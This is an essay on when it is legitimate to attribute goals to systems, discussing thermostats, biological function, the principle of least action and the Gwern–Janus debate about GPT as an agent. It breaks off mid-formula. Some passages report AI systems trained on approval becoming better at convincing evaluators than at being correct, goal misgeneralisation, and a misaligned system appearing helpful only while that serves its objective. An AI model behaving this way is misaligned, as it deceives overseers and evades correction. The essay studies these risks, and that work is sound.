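# When it is legitimate to describe a system as pursuing goals

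## What is being asked when a system is said to have a goal

Goal-directedness is the property of pursuing a goal, or the degree to which a system has that property. People attribute it to one another every day, and also to animals, companies, machines and sometimes lifeless matter. Philosophers have long disputed which of these attributions describe the world and which are only a convenient way of talking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996) traces the dispute to Plato, who attributed the purposes of living things to a divine craftsman, and Aristotle, who located them in the living things themselves. An explanation is teleological when it accounts for something by the end that the thing serves or reaches. In 1943 the mathematician Norbert Wiener and his colleagues extended the dispute to machines by proposing that purposeful behaviour, in animals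 and machines alike, is behaviour controlled by feedback. The dispute now matters in practice because people hand long tasks to AI software and need to know what it will do when circumstances change.

The statements "a river seeks the sea", "a thermostat tries to keep a room at 20 degrees" and "a chess program tries to win" all have a subject, a verb of striving and an end. It is much less clear that the same sort of fact would make each true.

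Water in a river flows down the local slope, which usually leads to the sea. If it leads to a desert basin instead, the river ends there, and nothing in the water works against that result. In an interview for the oral-history archive Web of Stories, the biologist Ernst Mayr put such cases in a separate class, which he called teleomatic. His examples were a stone that falls to the floor when he opens his hand and a red-hot piece of iron that cools to room temperature. Universal laws fix the end point in both cases, and Mayr saw no purpose in either.

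Unlike the river, the thermostat has a part that responds to the gap between the room's temperature and the setting, and the response tends to close the gap. The computer scientist John McCarthy thought this was enough for a very modest attribution. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), he credited a simple thermostat with three possible beliefs (the room is too cold, too hot, or OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK, but with no opinion on unrelated matters such as who won the battle of Waterloo.

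A conventional chess program compares possible moves, works out the likely replies and picks the move that leads to the position with the best score. A second program could, in principle, look up the same moves in an enormous table and win the same games without comparing anything. Someone who says that both programs try to win is making a claim about behaviour, while someone who says that only the first does, because it compares moves, is making a claim about what happens inside the program.

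### Terms, with a thermostat as the example

A *history* is the full sequence of what a system has observed and done so far. Part of a thermostat's history might run: 18.6 degrees, heater on; 19.7 degrees, heater on; 21 degrees, heater off.

A *policy* is a rule that says what a system does after every possible history. McCarthy's thermostat, set to 20, turns the heat off when the room reaches 21 degrees, turns it on when the room falls to 19, and in between leaves the heater as it is. A policy has to take in more than the latest reading because, at 20 degrees, the heater is on if the room has been warming from 19 and off if it has been cooling from 21. A policy also covers histories that never happen, so it includes what the thermostat would do at 45 degrees, even in a house that never gets that hot.

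An *outcome* is a state of the world that results from behaviour, described without mention of how it was reached. "The room is at 20 degrees at noon" is the same outcome whether the heater, the sun or a crowd of guests warmed the room. A *utility function* assigns numbers to outcomes or to histories, with higher numbers for better-ranked ones. For the thermostat, a natural choice is minus the distance from 20 degrees, which gives 0 to a room at 20 and −3 to a room at 17 or 23. A function on histories can also subtract a small penalty each time the heater switches on or off, which a function of the final temperature cannot do because different amounts of switching can lead to the same temperature.

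Economists often start from a plain ranking of outcomes instead. Korinek and Balwit (2022) point out in *Aligned with Whom* that every utility function yields a ranking, but some rankings correspond to no utility function. An example is a ranking that puts any gain in comfort, however small, above any saving of fuel, so that fuel matters only when comfort is equal.

An *optimizer* is a system that itself steers towards states that rank high on some measure. Merely ending up in such states, or being selected by something else for doing so, is not enough. Mayr's hot iron, left in a room at 20 degrees, ends up with the maximum score on the utility function above. But it would cool to 5 degrees just as readily in a room at 5 degrees, so it does not steer. Insulation may hold a room near 20 degrees, but the builder who chose it did the steering. A working thermostat is a better candidate for an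 optimizer, because it switches the heater on and off in response to the temperature.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) uses a stricter standard. It calls a system an optimizer only if the system searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. A thermostat does not qualify because it does no such search.

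### Four things that go by the name of "goal"

A company may want a chess program that keeps its customers entertained. Its engineers may choose between versions by the rating each one earns in play. The program's scoring routine is meant to rank positions. None of these facts settles what the program itself pursues, if anything, though people may call any of the three purposes "the program's goal".

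When the measure used in training is an imperfect stand-in for the designer's goal, training can reward something else. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which the designers wanted correct answers but trained AI systems on people's feedback, which rewarded approval. The systems became better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at producing correct answers.

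The measure also differs from the system's own goal, and Hubinger and colleagues built their framework on that difference. They call what a system is optimized to do its purpose, and what it optimizes for its goal. A bottle cap has a purpose, because a person searched among possible designs for one that would hold water in, but it has no goal. Humans have both, and the two do not match. Natural selection favoured whatever spread genes, to a first approximation, but people care little about how common their genes are, and some decide to have no children. Hubinger and colleagues call this an evocative analogy that would not survive close scrutiny, but it does show that a selection process can produce something with aims other than the measure it selected on.

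Function is the notion most easily mistaken for a goal, because biologists use it constantly and in similar sentences, such as "The heart's function is to pump blood." Most philosophical accounts try to distinguish a part's function from its accidental benefits (noses hold up glasses, but that is not their function). They also try to allow for malfunction, so that a damaged heart still has the function it performs badly. The philosopher Robert Cummins dropped the requirement to allow for malfunction. He defined a part's function as what it contributes to some capacity of the whole, so a heart that contributes nothing lacks the function.

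On any of these accounts, functions belong to parts and traits, while goals belong to behaviour or to the whole organism. The philosopher Samir Okasha observes in *Goal Attributions in Biology* (2022) that one can sensibly ask what a stag's antlers are for, but not what their goal is.

When a behaviour has both a function and a goal, the two may differ. Okasha discusses the philosopher Larry Wright's example of freshwater plankton that change their depth over the day. Experiments with artificial lamps show that the plankton follow the light, so Wright took constant light to be the goal and a constant oxygen supply to be the function. Okasha doubts the biology and thinks escape from predators is the more likely benefit, but he accepts the distinction. The difference is starker in ants infected by a parasite called the lancet liver fluke. The parasite makes them climb to the tip of a blade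 of grass each evening, which serves the fluke but puts the ants at risk of being eaten by sheep.

### Whether there is a goal, and which one

Whether a system has a goal and which goal it has are separate questions that call for different evidence. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) lists them separately for artificial systems. Whether a thermostat has a goal at all depends on how much a system needs in order to qualify as having one. Someone who is sure that a mouse running through a maze to some cheese has a goal can still be unsure what that goal is.

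In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) examine the example of a mouse that runs through a maze to a piece of cheese. The mouse may want that piece of cheese, any cheese, or relief from hunger. It may want the cheese now, or only want to secure it for later. Each added condition yields a slightly different goal, and a single successful run is compatible with all of them. More runs in the same maze will not help much to distinguish these goals, so one has to change something, such as swapping the cheese for another food.

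Machine learning has a precise version of this problem. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) defines a training environment as ambiguous between two objectives when exactly the same policies are optimal for both under every condition that occurs in training. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward on every training run, so we cannot tell from those runs which objective the agent has learned. Testing it in a maze with a blue door and a red object that is not a door could distinguish the two.

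Such divergence has happened in practice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an agent that researchers trained to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place. The agent was still skilled in the new levels, but it did not pursue the aim its trainers intended. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation.

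### Three senses of "legitimate"

A statement that a system has a goal can be legitimate because it is true, because it is useful for prediction, or because it is harmless shorthand for something else. McCarthy separated truth from usefulness. He counted an ascription as legitimate when it conveys the same information about a machine as it would about a person, and as useful when it helps someone understand, predict or repair the machine. By that standard, he thought it legitimate, though unnecessary, to say that a thermostat has beliefs.

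Describing thermostats as having beliefs was useful in his own house, if only slightly. It was too hot upstairs, and the family wondered whether the upstairs thermostat wrongly "believed" that it was cold there, or whether the furnace's thermostat was wrong about the water. Both guesses were false (a valve had stuck), but they were sensible things to check, and nobody needed a wiring diagram to think of them.

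How useful a description is also depends on who is using it. Korinek and Balwit call something an agent whenever it is useful to describe it as pursuing goals, and they accept that a robot may therefore be an agent while it is working and a piece of metal when somebody recycles it. This definition suits their analysis of delegation. But it would be an odd account of when it is true that a system has goals, because the robot's goals would then depend on who was asking.

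People who use "goal" as shorthand claim less than people who use it because it is useful. A biologist may say that worker honeybees eat the eggs of fellow workers because they want the queen's offspring reared instead. Okasha holds that the bee wants no such thing, and that the "goal" here is the behaviour's evolutionary function. The shorthand is harmless as long as everyone can translate it back into a statement about function.

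Saying that a system has a goal becomes harmful when someone draws conclusions from the wording. Portia spiders take detours to reach their prey, and experiments found that they choose each turn by a simple rule based on the horizontal lines in view, though they seem to plan the route in advance. A researcher who took the talk of planning literally would expect abilities the spider does not have.

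Realists and interpretivists about goals disagree on how closely the truth of a goal description is tied to its usefulness. Realism is the view that facts about the system settle whether it has a goal, regardless of who describes it. On this view, an observer can predict a system perfectly well by assuming a goal and still be wrong that it has one. Interpretivism is the view that having a goal just is being a system that people can describe or predict well by assuming one. Its best-known form is the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, the strategy of predicting a system by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) defends a related position, that whether a system has a goal is relative to commitments the observer has to choose.

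### Goals, habits and unobserved situations

A goal supports predictions that a habit does not. Korinek and Balwit describe a driver who sees a person walking up to a crosswalk and infers that the person means to cross. The driver then does not need to extrapolate leg movements. The inference also helps the driver predict behaviour in situations the driver has never seen. If roadworks close the crossing, for example, someone who wants to cross will probably look for another way over. The driver could not predict this from knowing only that the person walks along this pavement every morning.

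The psychologist Anthony Dickinson turned the contrast into a test, which Okasha describes. A rat learns to press a lever for a reward, and the experimenter then uses conditioning to make the reward unattractive. A rat that was pressing for the sake of the reward should now stop, and Dickinson counts continued pressing as habit. Both kinds of rat might have behaved in exactly the same way before the reward lost its value.

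McCarthy argued that even when we have a program's complete listing, ascribing beliefs to it may yield general statements about its behaviour that no finite number of simulations could supply. Testing an AI system before release has the same limit, because its developers can try only a finite number of situations.

There is now some direct evidence that trained systems can be predictable in this way. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) rewarded agents for reaching an object of a particular colour and shape in small mazes, then put them in mazes containing two objects and recorded which one they reached first. For most of these pairs, the reward had not specified which object to choose. The researchers used three quarters of the pairs to give each object a single score for each agent, and the scores correctly predicted the more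 frequent choice in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. Shape generally influenced the choices more than colour, although the designers had not asked for this. These are toy agents, and the new choices closely resembled the ones used to calculate the scores, so the result is a long way from predicting what a language model will do at work in a company. But it does show that behaviour can follow a stable order even where training left it open.

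For more capable systems, good conduct under observation is weaker evidence. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* warns that a system with the wrong objective may still look helpful because helpfulness serves that objective for now. A developer who takes the good conduct for a fixed habit will expect it to continue, while one who suspects a goal behind it has to ask when helpfulness would stop serving that goal. If the developer is mistaken about the goal, they will get that answer wrong.

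## Whether the principle of least action gives matter a goal

Ernst Mayr saw no purpose in a falling stone, but its fall looks more purposeful when physicists state the laws of motion as the principle of least action. They fix where and when the stone starts and stops, then compare its path with other paths between the same two events. For a fall like this one, the actual path has the lowest value of a quantity called the action. In the 1740s, the principle's first advocates took it as a sign that nature pursues an end, and physicists still slip into saying that particles "choose" their paths.

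### The principle, and a ball thrown upwards

The quantity is the action integral, written S. To calculate it for a path, take the kinetic energy at each moment, subtract the potential energy, and add up the difference over the whole time of travel:

S = ∫ (kinetic energy − potential energy) dt

Physicists call the expression inside the integral the Lagrangian. According to the principle, the actual path makes S stationary among nearby paths that start and end at the same places and times. "Stationary" means that a small change to the path makes no difference to S to a first approximation, just as a short step from the lowest point of a valley hardly changes a walker's height. A law of this form is called a variational principle.

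Suppose someone throws a 1 kg ball straight up and catches it at the same height 2 seconds later. Gravity is 10 m/s² and there is no air resistance. The trial paths have the form x = a·t(2 − t), where x is the height above the hand in metres, t is the time in seconds and a is the greatest height the ball reaches. They all start and end in the hand. Over the flight, the kinetic energy integrates to 4a²/3 and the potential energy to 40a/3, so the action, which is the first minus the second, is S = (4a² − 40a)/3.

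| Greatest height a (m) | Kinetic part | Potential part | S (joule-seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 21.3 | 53.3 | −32.0 |
| 5 | 33.3 | 66.7 | −33.3 |
| 6 | 48.0 | 80.0 | −32.0 |

S is lowest at a = 5. Newton's law gives the same path, because a ball that returns in 2 seconds must leave the hand at 10 m/s, and it then rises 5 metres. The physicist Richard Feynman explains the trade-off to students in *A special lecture*. Time spent high up lowers S, because the potential energy is subtracted. But the ball needs a lot of speed to go very high and return on time, and the kinetic energy then raises S more than the height lowers it.

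These trial paths are only one family, and the general proof covers all of them. Take the true path x(t) and add a small deviation η(t), which must be zero at both ends. Put the sum into the formula for S and keep only the terms that are proportional to η or to its rate of change. Integration by parts removes the rate of change, and the leftover terms vanish because η is zero at the ends. With V for the potential energy and V′ for its slope, what remains is:

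δS = ∫ [−m·(acceleration) − V′(x)]·η dt

This must be zero for every η, including one that is nonzero only very close to a single moment, so the bracket must be zero at every moment. Since −V′ is the force, that condition is Newton's law, force equals mass times acceleration. For the ball there is also a second-order part, ½∫m(dη/dt)² dt, which is never negative, so the ball's path has a lower S than every alternative.

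### Nature as a careful spender

The oldest principle of this kind comes from optics. In 1662 Pierre de Fermat showed that light travels between two points by the path that takes the least time. *The Principle of Least Action and Teleological Explanation in Physics* (Glick 2023) explains this with a comparison from Feynman. A lifeguard who runs faster than she swims reaches a swimmer soonest by covering extra distance on the sand before entering the water. Light is slower in water than in air, and it bends at the surface by the angle that minimizes its travel time. Leibniz thought Fermat's principle explained refraction better than Descartes's account, which relied on an analogy with colliding balls.

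Pierre Maupertuis wanted a principle that covered all of nature. In a paper he read in 1744, he proposed that nature minimizes a quantity he called action, which he defined as mass times speed times distance, added up along the path. (This differs from S, and physicists now use it to compare paths of equal energy instead of equal duration.) Maupertuis believed, like Newton, that light speeds up in a denser medium, so he thought Fermat had chosen the wrong quantity. He considered nature's economy a final cause, an end that the Creator had given nature and for the sake of which things happen as they do. Leonhard Euler had found an equivalent principle independently, probably earlier, and hoped that an inquiry into final causes would explain it.

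Maupertuis's idea that nature is economical failed, and historians have usually blamed a general hostility to final causes or Voltaire's satire of him. Veldman (2023), in *Mathematizing Metaphysics*, argues that it failed because nobody could put it into mathematics coherently. The idea has three requirements that each sound reasonable in words: the action has to behave like a budget, nature has to minimize it, and the principle has to cover every physical process.

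Action turned out to be a poor analogue of money, which has a clear zero and a difference between paying and being paid. Euler found that the sign and scale of the action make no difference to mechanics, and that it contains an additive constant, which leaves it without a clear zero. Maupertuis's sum also equals mass times speed squared, added up over time, because distance is speed multiplied by time. Leibniz had held that nature conserves mass times speed squared, and Patrick d'Arcy, one of the critics, asked whether nature was saving this quantity or keeping it constant.

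Curved mirrors provided a counterexample to the requirement that nature minimize the action. Jean d'Alembert and d'Arcy pointed out that light can reflect from a concave mirror at a point where its route is longer than the routes through neighbouring points on the mirror, so the path it takes is not a minimum. Textbooks often call such a path a maximum, but this is not quite right, because adding wiggles would make it longer still, as Gray and Taylor (2007) observe in *When action is not least*.

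Veldman does not think the mirror was decisive, because a determined defender could say that nature prefers a minimum wherever the geometry allows one. The demand that the principle be universal ruled out this defence. A balanced lever does not move, so its action is zero in any position, and in a collision the unknowns are the final velocities. For these cases Maupertuis wrote two new principles that resembled the first but minimized different quantities. In 1753 Euler tried to prove that the principle for bodies at rest and the principle for moving bodies were the same. One step had no mathematical justification, so he appealed to nature's intention to be sparing. The result had the wrong sign, which turned a minimum into a maximum, and Euler wrote that the difference was "of no consequence in Nature itself". He stopped defending the principle publicly at about that time. Joseph-Louis Lagrange,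 who generalized it, called it a simple result of the laws of mechanics.

This account convincingly explains why the idea that nature is economical failed, but it does not address a weaker claim. Leibniz had required only that some quantity be at a maximum or a minimum, and Veldman deliberately sets that kind of teleology aside. The modern principle is also much more unified than Maupertuis's. With a suitable Lagrangian, it even covers a charged particle moving at close to the speed of light. Someone could therefore reject the idea that nature is economical and still say that the ball's goal is to make S stationary, or to reach the end of its path in the way that does so.

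### Testing the argument

The argument for this thinner claim has two premises about physics: the action S singles out the actual path among the alternatives, and it does so through a feature of the whole path, including the end. The third premise is about goals, and it holds that anything whose behavior is singled out by such a feature is pursuing that feature, or that end.

The first premise sounds stronger than it is, because standing out is not the same as being best. A mass on a spring shows the difference. If x is its actual motion and η a deviation that is zero at both ends, then

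S(x + η) − S(x) = ½ ∫ [m(dη/dt)² − kη²] dt

where k is the stiffness of the spring. The first-order terms have dropped out, as they must for an actual path, and what remains is called the second variation. Now let the deviation be a sine wave of height ε that fits n half-waves into the time τ for which we follow the mass. The difference becomes:

(mε²τ/4) · [(nπ/τ)² − ω²]

Here ω is 2π divided by the spring's period. If the period is 2 seconds, ω = π. When we follow the mass for 0.8 seconds, the bracket is positive for every n, and the actual path has the lowest S. When we follow it for 1.5 seconds, the bracket is about −5.5 for n = 1 and +7.7 for n = 2, so some nearby paths have a lower S than the actual path and others have a higher S. Mathematicians then call the actual path a saddle point of S, after the middle of a saddle, which is the lowest point from front to back and the highest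 from side to side.

*Condition for minimal Harmonic Oscillator Action* (Moriconi, 2021) proves with elementary calculus that the change comes at exactly half a period. Moriconi compares this to routes on a globe. An arc of a great circle is the shortest route between two points only if it covers less than half the circle. A longer arc is still as straight as a path on a sphere can be, but going round the other side is shorter. For most other forces that do not change with time, S also becomes a saddle point if the path is long enough. *When action is not least for systems with action-dependent Lagrangians* (2022) gives the general rule that S in a conservative system is a minimum until the path reaches its first "kinetic focus", roughly the point where motions that began with slightly different velocities come together again. Gray and Taylor show that the path can reach this point before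 or after half a period, depending on the force, and that S is never a true maximum. A ball in uniform gravity has no kinetic focus, so its path minimizes S however long the flight lasts.

Nothing special happens to the mass or the spring at the end of the first second. Every short piece of the motion still minimizes S, but the motion over the full 1.5 seconds does not. Whether S is "least" therefore depends partly on how long a stretch of motion the physicist considers, and it would be strange for the mass's goal to depend on that.

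A goal needs some ranking of better and worse, so it doesn't help to say that the goal is to make the action S stationary, whether or not it is lowest. A path at a saddle point of S is better than some of its neighbours and worse than others. One could invent a measure that ranks every path obeying Newton's law above the rest, but the same could be done for any law of motion, so such a measure could hardly be what makes the principle of least action special.

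The second premise, that the end of the path helps to single it out, is true, but whoever sets the problem chooses that end. If we ask for a flight of 3 seconds instead of 2, the same calculation gives a ball that leaves the hand at 15 m/s and rises 11.25 metres. It gives a path for a flight of any length, so it is no evidence that the ball prefers a particular ending. Glick argues similarly that, for light, the source and the destination are both premises of the explanation, and that saying a ray took its path in order to reach the destination wrongly suggests that the destination was special. The thrower may well have wanted the ball back in 2 seconds and chosen her throw accordingly, but that goal is hers rather than the ball's.

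Sometimes the endpoints do not determine a single path. If the mass on the spring starts from its resting position, it returns there after half a period, however large the swing. Infinitely many motions share those endpoints, and all of them make S stationary. No motion that makes S stationary takes the mass from its resting position to anywhere else in that time.

Suppose a passer-by bats the ball sideways at 3 m/s when it is at the top of its flight, 5 metres up. It lands a second later, 3 metres from the hand. Nothing in its motion after the blow tends to bring it back to the endpoint we used to calculate its path. By contrast, when someone opens a window, a thermostat keeps the heater on for longer. There may be more to having a goal than resisting disturbance, but the ball doesn't resist disturbance at all.

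The blow is itself a force, and if we include it in the Lagrangian, the whole flight again makes S stationary between the throw and the new landing place. But this works as a reply only because we move the endpoint to wherever the ball landed, which means that no blow of this kind could ever make the ball miss its supposed goal. When people and animals fail to get what they are after, what they do next is some of the best evidence of what it was. We can't get this evidence from the ball, because on this account it never fails.

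Nor is there only one quantity that the ball could be said to pursue. Reversing the sign of S, as Euler did, is no more than relabelling, since to minimize S is to maximize −S. But other Lagrangians are different in substance and still give the same motion. Take this one for the 1 kg ball, where v is its velocity and g is gravity:

v⁴/12 + gxv² − g²x²

Its integral is stationary when (v² + 2gx)(acceleration + g) = 0. The first bracket is positive throughout the flight, so the acceleration must be −g, as before. Among the trial paths that rise above the hand, the new integral is again lowest at a = 5, with a value of −1,000, but it ranks the other paths differently. The usual integral is −32 for heights of both 4 and 6 metres, whereas the new one is about −887 for 4 metres and −845 for 6. If the ball had a preference between those two paths, we could not tell from its flight which ranking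 expressed it. Physicists have good reasons to favour the usual Lagrangian, including its simplicity, but those are reasons for choosing a formula and not evidence of what the ball prefers.

Finally, Newton's law gives the whole flight from the starting height and speed, without reference to the catch. Feynman explains why a statement about the whole path can agree with a statement about each instant. If S is lowest for the entire path, it must also be lowest for every piece of it, because otherwise changing one piece could lower the total. Over a very short piece, only the slope of the potential matters, and the slope gives the force.

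Physicists can derive Newton's law from the principle of least action and the principle from Newton's law, as Terekhovich (2015) points out in *Metaphysics of the Principle of Least Action*, so deriving the principle from the law does not prove that the law is more fundamental. An observer who describes a mouse's habits instead of its goal loses predictions about new situations, but a physicist who uses Newton's law instead of the principle loses none about a thrown ball, because the two agree on every possible flight. Newton's law also allows for friction, which the principle in this form does not.

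The principle is still useful. In the same lecture, Feynman uses a similar minimum principle to estimate how much charge a pair of nested metal cylinders can store. The true electric field has the least energy of all the fields compatible with the voltages, so a rough guess at the field gives an answer that is slightly too high, and the lowest of several answers is the most accurate. When the outer cylinder is twice as wide as the inner one, his first guess gives 1.5 and an improved guess gives 1.444, while the exact value is 1.4423. The method would be just as useful if nobody had ever thought of fields as saving energy.

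### Feynman's many paths

These tests don't explain why S has anything to do with how things move. Feynman's explanation comes from quantum mechanics. He describes the particle as if it had a purpose, saying that it "smells all the paths in the neighborhood" and chooses among them, but the calculation behind this metaphor involves no choosing.

Physicists find the probability that a particle will get from one place and time to another by adding up a contribution from every possible path. Each contribution has the same size but its own phase, like the direction of a clock hand. The phase is S/ħ, where S is the path's action and ħ is a constant of nature, about 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. Around most paths, a slight change of route alters S by many times ħ, so the hands of neighbouring paths point in all directions and their contributions cancel. Where S is stationary, neighbouring paths have almost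 the same phase and their contributions reinforce each other.

For the thrown ball, a trial path that peaks at a height of *a* metres has an action S that exceeds the actual path's by 4(*a* − 5)²/3. Its phase is within one radian of the actual path's only if it peaks within about 10⁻¹⁷ metres of the 5-metre mark. That distance is far smaller than an atomic nucleus, so an observer sees the ball follow a single path.

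This account also resolves the puzzle about saddle points, because cancellation depends on how quickly S changes from one path to the next, not on whether S is high or low. Diffraction experiments support the idea that the other paths matter, since light spreads out when an obstacle blocks some of the routes it could have taken.

Ben-Menahem (2018), in *Causation in Science*, concludes that the quantum explanation "completely defeats the teleological interpretation" of the principle. In Glick's reconstruction, Ben-Menahem argues that we can derive the principle from the sum over paths as a limiting case, so we should regard it as a consequence of that theory. Since the theory involves no purposes, she reasons, neither does the principle.

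He objects to almost every step. The derivation lets ħ shrink to zero, but ħ is actually small and nonzero. Agreement between two theories in the everyday domain does not by itself settle which one explains the other. The sum over paths does not describe causes either. The paths run through an abstract space of possible configurations, so their "interference" is not like that of ripples on a pond, and Feynman himself seems to have treated them as a tool for calculation. He adds that even a derived principle may capture something real about what depends on what.

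The point about agreement is the weakest of these. The sum over paths also works for electrons, where the classical principle breaks down, so it is natural to give the quantum theory priority. But Glick is right that something can have purposes even if it is derived from something without them. A person's search for her keys presumably also follows from physical laws that don't involve goals, yet she still has the goal of finding them. The ball does nothing to correct its path when someone knocks it off course, and we picked its supposed end. Both facts count against its having a goal, and neither depends on the quantum derivation.

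### A constraint on how things can move

Glick thinks the principle can still provide explanations. He uses the philosopher Marc Lange's distinction between constraints and coincidences. A coincidence is a pattern that happens to hold because of what the particular forces are like. A constraint limits what the forces could have been like, and would have held even if the forces had been different. Conservation of energy is the usual example. We don't need to follow the forces on a pendulum from moment to moment to explain why it never swings higher than its release point, because a higher swing would create energy from nothing.

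The principle of least action has some claim to the same status, because it survived a large change in the underlying laws. When Einstein's relativity replaced Newton's laws of motion, physicists could keep the principle by changing the Lagrangian. Max Planck thought this put it highest among physical laws. Glick leaves open whether the principle is a constraint or a coincidence, but remarks that a coincidence would be puzzling.

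Unlike an ordinary causal explanation, an explanation of this kind does not start from earlier events and work forward. It also differs from the usual explanations by purpose, where the end is a later state that is good for the agent, as when someone drinks because she is thirsty. The principle picks out no later state as good for the ball, and a stationary S is a property of the whole flight, not a later state that the ball reaches. Glick does not rule out a broader sense of teleology that would include constraints on whole histories. But that sense would also have to include conservation of energy, and hardly anyone wants to say that a pendulum swings in order to keep its energy constant. He and Ben-Menahem are closer here than their dispute suggests, because she also counts the principle among the constraints that science places on possible change.

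### If the other paths are real

Terekhovich makes the strongest case for taking the principle literally. He thinks the alternative paths are more than a device for calculation, though most physicists regard them as mathematical fictions. He proposes that the world has two levels, the possible and the actual. On the level of the possible, a system moves along all its possible histories at once. These histories have a kind of being but do not exist in the way that tables do, and nobody can observe them. They combine, much as the contributions do in Feynman's sum, to produce the one history that exists on the level of the actual.

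Terekhovich takes his explanation of why one history becomes actual from Leibniz, who held that every possible thing strives to exist in proportion to its degree of "essence" or perfection. He suggests that the action, S, is a physical measure of this essence. On this view, the history that becomes actual has the most essence and combines the greatest number of possibilities.

The proposal is attractive partly because physicists cannot state the principle without mentioning paths that nothing follows. It also offers an answer to the worry that the ball would have to know its destination in advance, which Feynman described by saying that "all your instincts on cause and effect go haywire". If the system is already on every possible path, it does not need to foresee anything.

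Its central notion, essence, is hard to pin down, however. Terekhovich acknowledges that the action S does not have to be at a minimum, so more essence cannot simply mean less action, as it first seems to. He offers no independent way to measure essence, and a history appears to have the most of it simply because it is the one that happens. He also says that the link with quantum mechanics is an analogy. The physics of the sum over paths would be the same if the unobserved paths were fictions, so no experiment on balls or electrons could favour his view over the ordinary one.

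Other philosophers have tried to ground the principle in dispositions, which are tendencies like the fragility of a glass. Brian Ellis argued that every lasting object is by its nature disposed to move in accordance with the principle. Joel Katzav objected that the principle involves comparing values of the action that a system might have had, which fits badly with the view that a thing's dispositions determine how it must behave. Even if Ellis is right, a disposition is not enough for a goal, since a fragile glass tends to break when it falls without trying to break.

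Terekhovich's own picture would not give the ball a goal either, even if it were true. It attributes the striving to the ball's possible histories, each of which tends towards its own existence, including those in which the ball never comes back. He writes that the ball does not need to choose or calculate anything.

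## Reading physical laws as the aims of agents

Reasoning as if a thrown ball had a goal might be the best way to predict it, even though the ball gives no evidence of having one. Gwern Branwen, an essayist, and Janus, a pseudonymous AI researcher, disagreed about this kind of reasoning when discussing GPT, OpenAI's family of language models trained to predict the next piece of a text. Gwern had suggested that people who spend enough time with GPT come to see it as an agent interested only in playing roles. Janus found this as unnatural as thinking of physics as an agent who cares only about making the universe obey its laws. Janus wrote that such an agent is at best an epicycle, one of the extra circles that astronomers once added to planetary orbits to save the theory that everything went round the Earth.

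Gwern quotes the remark in an appendix to *The Scaling Hypothesis* and accepts the comparison. He thinks the agent is more like the Sun at the centre of the planets, an idea that is counterintuitive but simpler and more useful.

Part of Janus's objection was that a law differs from the things that obey it. The laws of physics govern people, who have goals, but nobody blames the laws of physics when a student fails an exam. GPT can likewise write the lines of a villain or a saint, and any goals belong to the character. Janus also worried about false predictions. An agent that cared about predicting text would presumably try to make the text easier to predict. The blogger Scott Alexander points out in *Janus' Simulators* that a person with the job of predicting a text might phone the librarian. GPT's original training gave it no reason to do anything of the kind, because it scored each prediction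 against existing text and never scored the consequences of making it. (Developers now add other kinds of training, so this argument does not carry over to current chatbots unchanged.)

### Rivers, and networks that learn about rivers

Gwern's defence contains a claim about rivers and a claim about neural networks, and they need different evidence.

Gwern argues that it is correct to say that a river tries to find the path that minimizes its energy. He means that someone with a map can predict that the river will turn left, then right, then meander across a flat stretch, without simulating the currents. He does not mean that a spirit in the river longs for the ocean. He calls this description true, useful and "mathematically equivalent" to the step-by-step one. He thinks the same shortcut works for orbits, light and evolution, where one can find the quantity that the system "wants" to minimize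 or maximize and then work out which course does so.

The map predicts the river's course because water responds only to conditions where it is, not because the river minimizes anything over its whole course. Water that minimized its height would climb a low ridge to reach a deeper valley beyond. Instead, it fills the hollow behind the ridge and stays there unless it spills over. Someone who traces the river on a map also follows the slope, just in larger steps. The principle of least action also concerns a different quantity from height. Water settles at the bottom of a valley because internal friction turns its motion into heat, and without friction it would slosh about forever. The ordinary principle leaves friction out, so it cannot explain why the water settles.

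Gwern's second claim responds to a proposal to make AI safer by removing all human writing and video from the training data, leaving only data such as river flows and planetary orbits. Gwern doubts that this would guarantee a model with no trace of agency. A network under pressure to predict many different systems efficiently might learn one general routine that it could apply to any system and any quantity, and then "think like an agent".

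This could be true even if rivers have no goals, since people also find it convenient to reason about rivers as if they had them. A perfect description of rivers would not guarantee that it is true. Gwern concedes that a network would probably not learn the routine from Pluto's orbit alone, because there is only one system and one quantity, and the network can treat both as fixed. He says nobody can tell in advance whether a few thousand other solar systems would be enough. He also doubts that a single randomly chosen computer program would teach a network anything about agency, because such a program runs without minimizing anything.

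A network that had learned to calculate least-energy paths would have a routine for making predictions, but that would not be enough for it to pursue a goal of its own. It would also have to use something like that routine to choose its outputs for their effects. Gwern's view that a sufficiently accurate simulation of an agent is an agent does not apply here, because the thing being simulated, a river, is not an agent.

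### Friction and the limits of the shortcut

In October 2025 another blogger criticized the shortcut itself in *Gwern is Wrong About Variational Principles*. The blogger argues that Gwern's own example fails because the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe viscous fluids such as water, do not come from a variational principle. Neither does the Boltzmann equation for gases, and physicists have to add a term by hand to account for friction.

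The blogger cites a general test. A force field has a potential energy only if the work it does between two points is the same along every route. Similarly, an equation of motion comes directly from a variational principle only if it has a certain symmetry: nudging the path at one moment must affect the equation at a second moment exactly as a nudge at the second would affect it at the first. Take a falling ball with air drag:

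m·(acceleration) + c·(velocity) + mg = 0

where c is the strength of the drag. Swapping the two moments reverses the sign of a term once for each time derivative it contains. Acceleration contains two, so its sign comes back, but velocity contains only one, and the equation fails the test.

This rules out less than the blogger suggests. If we multiply the whole equation by the growing factor e^(ct/m), it passes. The integral

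∫ e^(ct/m) · (kinetic energy − potential energy) dt

is stationary exactly when the ball obeys the law with drag. There is also a cruder method that works for any law at all. A cup of tea that is y degrees warmer than the room cools at a rate of about ky, where k is a constant. So the integral

∫ (dy/dt + ky)² dt

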